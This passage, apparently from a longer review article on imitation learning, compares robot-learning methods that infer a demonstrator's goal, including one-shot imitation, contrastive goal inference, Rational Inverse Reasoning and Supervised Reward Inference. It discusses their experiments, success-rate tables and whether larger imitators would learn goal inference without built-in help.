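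Ghugare and colleagues tested requests for a better outcome than any in the recordings. Each demonstrator collected one of two keys, and the student had to collect both. A version of their goal replacement for such requests improved the feedforward network's results. But the student had seen each half of the task, so this too was a new combination of familiar parts.

The methods that help with milder novelty are likely to fall short on new kinds of goals. Stitching can build routes only from recorded states and actions, plus short bridges between them. Pretraining on text may teach an imitator what "balance the spoon on the rim of the cup" means, but not the fine control needed to do it. Guided Strategy Discovery could even hinder the imitator, because it doesn't reward variety where the demonstrators' behavior suggests that variety is irrelevant, and a new kind of goal may depend on that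 variety.

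## Do students built to infer a goal from a demonstration handle new goals better?

In most of the tests so far, someone gave the student the new goal or searched for a code that produced it. Some systems instead receive a demonstration of a task absent from their training and must work out its purpose before acting in their own scene. Their designers build in goal inference and supply whatever it needs, rather than relying on mixed recordings to make the inference worthwhile.

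### A demonstration as the instruction

*One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design that later work followed. It trained a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same block-stacking task, with the blocks starting in different places. The network took one demonstration as input and learned to predict the actions in the other. Repeating the first demonstration's movements would fail because the blocks were in different places, so the network had to extract something closer to the intended arrangement. At test time, it was given a single demonstration of a new arrangement and tried to build it without further training.

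This is still behavioral cloning, but training also uses information about which recordings show the same task. Pairing those recordings has the same effect as moving the food and water before every trip, because knowing the goal then improves the predictions. The lack of such pairing helps explain why GROOT-1 copied the arm's path in a video. It learned to reproduce the same recording it had just encoded, so storing the path was enough.

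Researchers now often call this approach in-context imitation because the student adapts to the demonstration while its weights stay fixed. It doesn't always work; Jang and colleagues got poor results with videos of people.

### Practice first, then explain

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train an agent that receives no demonstrations at all until the test. What it has instead is practice in a simulator:

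1. The agent looks through the states it has visited, picks one from the least visited region and makes it the next goal.
2. It tries to reach that goal and stores the attempt.
3. A scoring network learns which later states belong with a given state and action, by contrasting them with states from other attempts.
4. The policy learns to choose actions that score well for the current goal, with a small bonus for randomness.
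5. An inference network learns to estimate the goal from the agent's own states and actions.

At test time, the inference network estimates the goal behind one demonstration and the policy heads for it.

The method treats the demonstrator as someone who pursues a goal efficiently but with some randomness. The posterior for goal g after a trajectory τ is then

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp(Σ r_g(sₜ, aₜ)) / Z_g,

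where r_g is the reward for reaching g, and Z_g measures how much of that reward the possible trajectories collect overall. Z_g is large for a goal that is easy to reach. Passing through such a place is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrator wanted to be there.

Wantlin and colleagues show with a two-state example what happens without this correction. In state 1, one action keeps the agent there, and the other moves it to state 2 with probability ½. No action leaves state 2. A demonstrator who wants to reach state 2 keeps choosing the second action, but may have to wait. If each step counts half as much as the one before, two thirds of the demonstrator's weighted time falls in state 1. A method that treats time spent as a sign of reward therefore assigns state 1 the higher reward, and its student stays there forever. The demonstrator's real goal is easy to infer from its actions, because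 anyone who wanted state 1 would have chosen the other action.

The inference network learns from the agent's own attempts. Hard goals take longer in these attempts, so the training data already reflects how hard each goal is, and the network never calculates Z_g. The most successful version gives each step of the demonstration its own bell curve over goals and multiplies the curves, much as the corridor student multiplied the evidence from each tile.

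Wantlin and colleagues tested the agent with a two-jointed arm, an arm that pushes an object, and the four-legged Ant robot. An expert policy demonstrated how to reach 2,000 randomly drawn goals. On all three tasks, the agent earned a larger share of the expert's reward than earlier methods, including one that had trained on the expert's own recordings.

These demonstrations required little inference, though. The expert reached its goal and stayed there, so the last state showed the goal, and Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that copying the last state is a strong baseline. The tests mostly measured whether the agent could reach places it had not learned to reach from demonstrations. The agent learned to do this through 20 to 60 million steps of practice, depending on the robot, and the practice goals probably included many close to the test goals.

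Three further tests used demonstrations of an Ant robot running, jumping or flipping. The last state wouldn't work as the goal of a jump, because the robot has landed by then. The agent inferred that the demonstrations aimed for a certain position and speed or a certain rate of rotation, and it imitated them better than the earlier methods did. But the researchers had to add velocities to the list of possible goals, and practice grew to 600 million steps. They also trained each type of policy with a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results vary from run to run.

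### A program that makes the demonstration sensible

Someone who carries a mug to a coaster may care only that it ends up there, or also that nothing spills on the way. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) look for the goal that would have made the demonstration a reasonable plan. Their system needs only one to three demonstrations of a task and no training on robot recordings.

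The system first converts camera images of each scene into a list of objects with their shapes, labels and relations, such as "on" and "in". A vision-language model then proposes several short Python programs. Each program takes a scene and returns the robot's goals, their order and any constraints. For example, a program might find all the utensils, sort them by size and return the goal of putting them upright in a pot in that order.

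A planner scores the proposals. It discards any program whose goals the demonstration did not satisfy, then looks for other ways in which the demonstrator could have satisfied them. The probability of choosing a plan is

p(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β · F),

where F is the cost of carrying out the plan. F is low if there are many cheap ways to do it, so a plan that works only with one lucky grasp gets little credit. In the simpler of the two sets of tests, β was 0.5, which makes a plan about 150 times less likely if it costs 10 units more. If the demonstrator took such a detour, a program that treats the detour as pointless scores badly, and one that includes a stop along the way scores well.

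The system also favors specific goals that the demonstration would rarely satisfy by chance. Suppose only 1% of the low-effort ways to put the mug on the coaster keep it upright throughout. A demonstration that keeps it upright is about 100 times as likely if the demonstrator meant to do so as if they did not. A system that considered effort alone would miss this, because keeping the mug upright takes hardly any extra work.

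The vision-language model receives the scores and notes on what failed, then revises its programs. After a few rounds, the system runs the best program on a new scene, and the planner works out the movements without reusing any of the original trajectory.

Zandonati and colleagues designed 35 tasks in a two-dimensional world, such as moving the largest triangle to the top right and then the other triangles to the bottom left. Ten of the tasks also involved conditions, counting or a particular order. The table gives success rates in scenes with new objects and positions. In the comparison system, the same vision-language model could revise its own programs but received no scores from the planner.

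| | Spatial tasks, one demonstration | Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | Harder tasks, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planner scores | 30% | 59% | 24% |
| Without planner scores | 19% | 22% | 14% |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to three nearly doubled the success rate on spatial tasks when the planner scored the programs, but hardly changed it otherwise. People also had trouble inferring the goal, and the 23 survey participants whose answers counted often misidentified the task. The system did better with three demonstrations than people who had seen one.

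On a real robot arm, the system found the right program for three of four longer tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three. The researchers judged 42% of its plans for new scenes successful with one demonstration and 57% with three. Missed and dropped grasps caused further failures when the arm carried out the plans. Without planner scores, success after three demonstrations was 10%, and none of the programs expressed the right intent. Those successes came from programs for other goals that happened to produce the right result, so success in a new scene is not enough to show that a student has inferred the goal.

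The system has a planner that can already pick up, move and place objects, and a language for goals. In the two-dimensional tests, every goal was to put objects in one of six named regions or in a combination of them. One of the worked examples in the prompt put the red objects at the top right, and one of the test tasks was to move the red circle to the top-right corner. The system had to find the right combination of familiar parts, so it could not infer a wholly new kind of goal.

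It also cannot recognize a goal that the demonstrator failed to achieve. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it elsewhere, every program whose goal is to have the mug on the coaster gets a probability of zero. Hindsight goals have the same weakness.

### Learning rewards from gestures and mistakes

In *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the training data for each of many tasks contain recordings of someone's behavior and a separate set of states labeled with the reward for that task. One network turns the recordings into a code, and another uses the code to predict the reward in any state. When the student receives recordings of a new task, the networks produce a reward function, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize it over 5 or 10 million steps of practice.

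The labels avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that many combinations of rewards and planning fit the same behavior. They show which rewards go with which behavior, so the demonstrator doesn't have to be competent. A person who always reaches for the mirror image of the target is as informative as one who reaches for the target, provided the people in the training data made the same mistake.

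Averaging rewards also does less harm than averaging actions. In the corridor, averaged actions led toward neither destination. If a student assigns 80% probability to the left-hand destination and averages rewards instead, it predicts a reward of 0.8 for that destination and 0.2 for the other, so its policy goes left. Schwarzer and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy for the average reward also earns the most on average across the possible rewards.

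The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or carry an object to one. In the gesture demonstrations, the arm reached toward where the object should go without picking anything up. In the misleading demonstrations, it circled around a wrong position. The score is the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that the student closes, so it is negative if the student ends up farther away than it started.

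Schwarzer and colleagues also trained two variants of their student with the same basic design. One predicts the goal's coordinates, which a scripted controller then acts on. The other is trained on labels from a scripted controller to predict the right action in each state. The last column shows results with 80 training tasks instead of 1,280 and, for the students that label states, 100 labeled states per task instead of 10,000.

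| What the student predicts | Carrying, gestures | Reaching, misleading | Carrying, misleading | Carrying, misleading, little data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Goal coordinates | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Right actions | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Recorded actions, one task at a time | 0.00 | −0.93 | 0.00 | – |

The last row is ordinary behavioral cloning. Its failure shows very little, because it was trained on recordings of only one task and had no other information. Nothing in the recordings of gestures indicated that anything needed carrying.

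The student that predicted actions is more informative. It is a form of in-context imitation, and it did about as well as the student that inferred rewards, although nothing in its training required it to output a goal or a reward. With little data, it did far better. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which can exploit small errors in a predicted reward and produce a very different policy, whereas small errors in predicted actions have a limited effect.

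The goals in these tests were only slightly new. They came from the same box as the training goals, which measured about 60 by 30 by 25 cm. A new goal is on average about 2 cm from the nearest training goal when there are 1,280 of them, and about 5 cm away when there are 80. The tests are still useful for measuring how many training goals a student needs to infer a goal from behavior. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states each, the student that predicted actions already scored 0.86 at reaching after misleading demonstrations.

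Schwarzer and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, argue that a learned reward would have the advantage if the environment changed. This is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

### Did the cloning students have a fair chance?

If a system with built-in goal inference outperforms an imitator that has a similar-sized network and was trained on the same recordings, the imitator probably failed to learn something from the recordings alone. None of these studies makes that comparison.

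Wantlin and colleagues trained a goal-conditioned cloner on the expert's recordings, but used it mainly to compare two ways of estimating the goal. The cloner had no practice of its own, while their agent had tens of millions of practice steps and no recordings, so a difference between the two would reflect practice as much as inference. Zandonati and colleagues did not run a cloner. Their comparison instead shows what the planner's scores add to a vision-language model.

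The most closely matched comparison is between two of Schwarzer and colleagues' own students, one that predicted rewards and one that predicted actions. They used the same recordings and sets of tasks, and nearly the same network. The reward student went through its training data four times as often and then practiced in the simulator, but it had no clear advantage. In these tests, then, a student trained only to predict the right actions inferred as much about a new goal as it needed.

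Unlike an ordinary imitator of mixed recordings, that student was given recordings grouped by task, and its labels gave the right action even where the demonstrator had done something else. If the demonstrators were competent, their own actions could serve as the labels, and only the grouping would differ, as in Duan and colleagues' pairs. So the advantage of these systems over ordinary cloning may come less from representing the goal explicitly than from training on examples where information about the goal helps predict the right action.

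One could test this by training two students with the same network on the same competent demonstrations, grouping the recordings by task for only one of them. A third student could be trained on the grouped recordings and also learn to predict an explicit goal or reward. All three would then be tested on demonstrations of goals well outside the training range.

### Could larger imitators close the gap?

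Schwarzer and colleagues lean toward the view that built-in inference compensates for small networks and narrow data, and that a large enough imitator would learn to infer the goal without it. Some of their results support this view. They used an older test in which simulated demonstrators plan badly in various ways. A competing method first learns a model of how the demonstrator plans, then works backward to the reward. Their network has no built-in knowledge of planning and maps behavior straight to rewards. With about 5,000 labeled examples, it did at least as well as the competing method for every kind of demonstrator.

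More variety also helped the student that predicted actions. With 100 labeled states per task, increasing the number of tasks from 80 to 1,280 raised its score from 0.70 to 0.78 at carrying and from 0.86 to 0.96 at reaching. But the new goals came from the same small box, and nobody varied the size of the network.

The results from *Rational Inverse Reasoning* suggest the opposite. Its vision-language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, are far larger than any of the students above and learned from far more varied data. Without the planner, they rarely found the demonstrator's intent. More attempts hardly helped on the harder two-dimensional tasks, where the right program was often missing even from their ten best guesses. With the planner's scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached human accuracy on the two-dimensional tasks within five guesses. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may need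 the planner less. Neither was trained specifically to predict what a demonstrator does next, so their failures are only indirect evidence about large imitators.

Zhou and colleagues' tests on LIBERO are more direct evidence, since they involved large policies trained to imitate, and these kept reaching for an object's old location. Their size did not make up for the nearly identical layouts in their demonstrations, and a larger network also has more room to store routes. Singh and Kanjilal's rearranged scenes, like Duan and colleagues' pairs, changed which solutions could fit the training data, which seems a more promising way to close the gap than scale alone.
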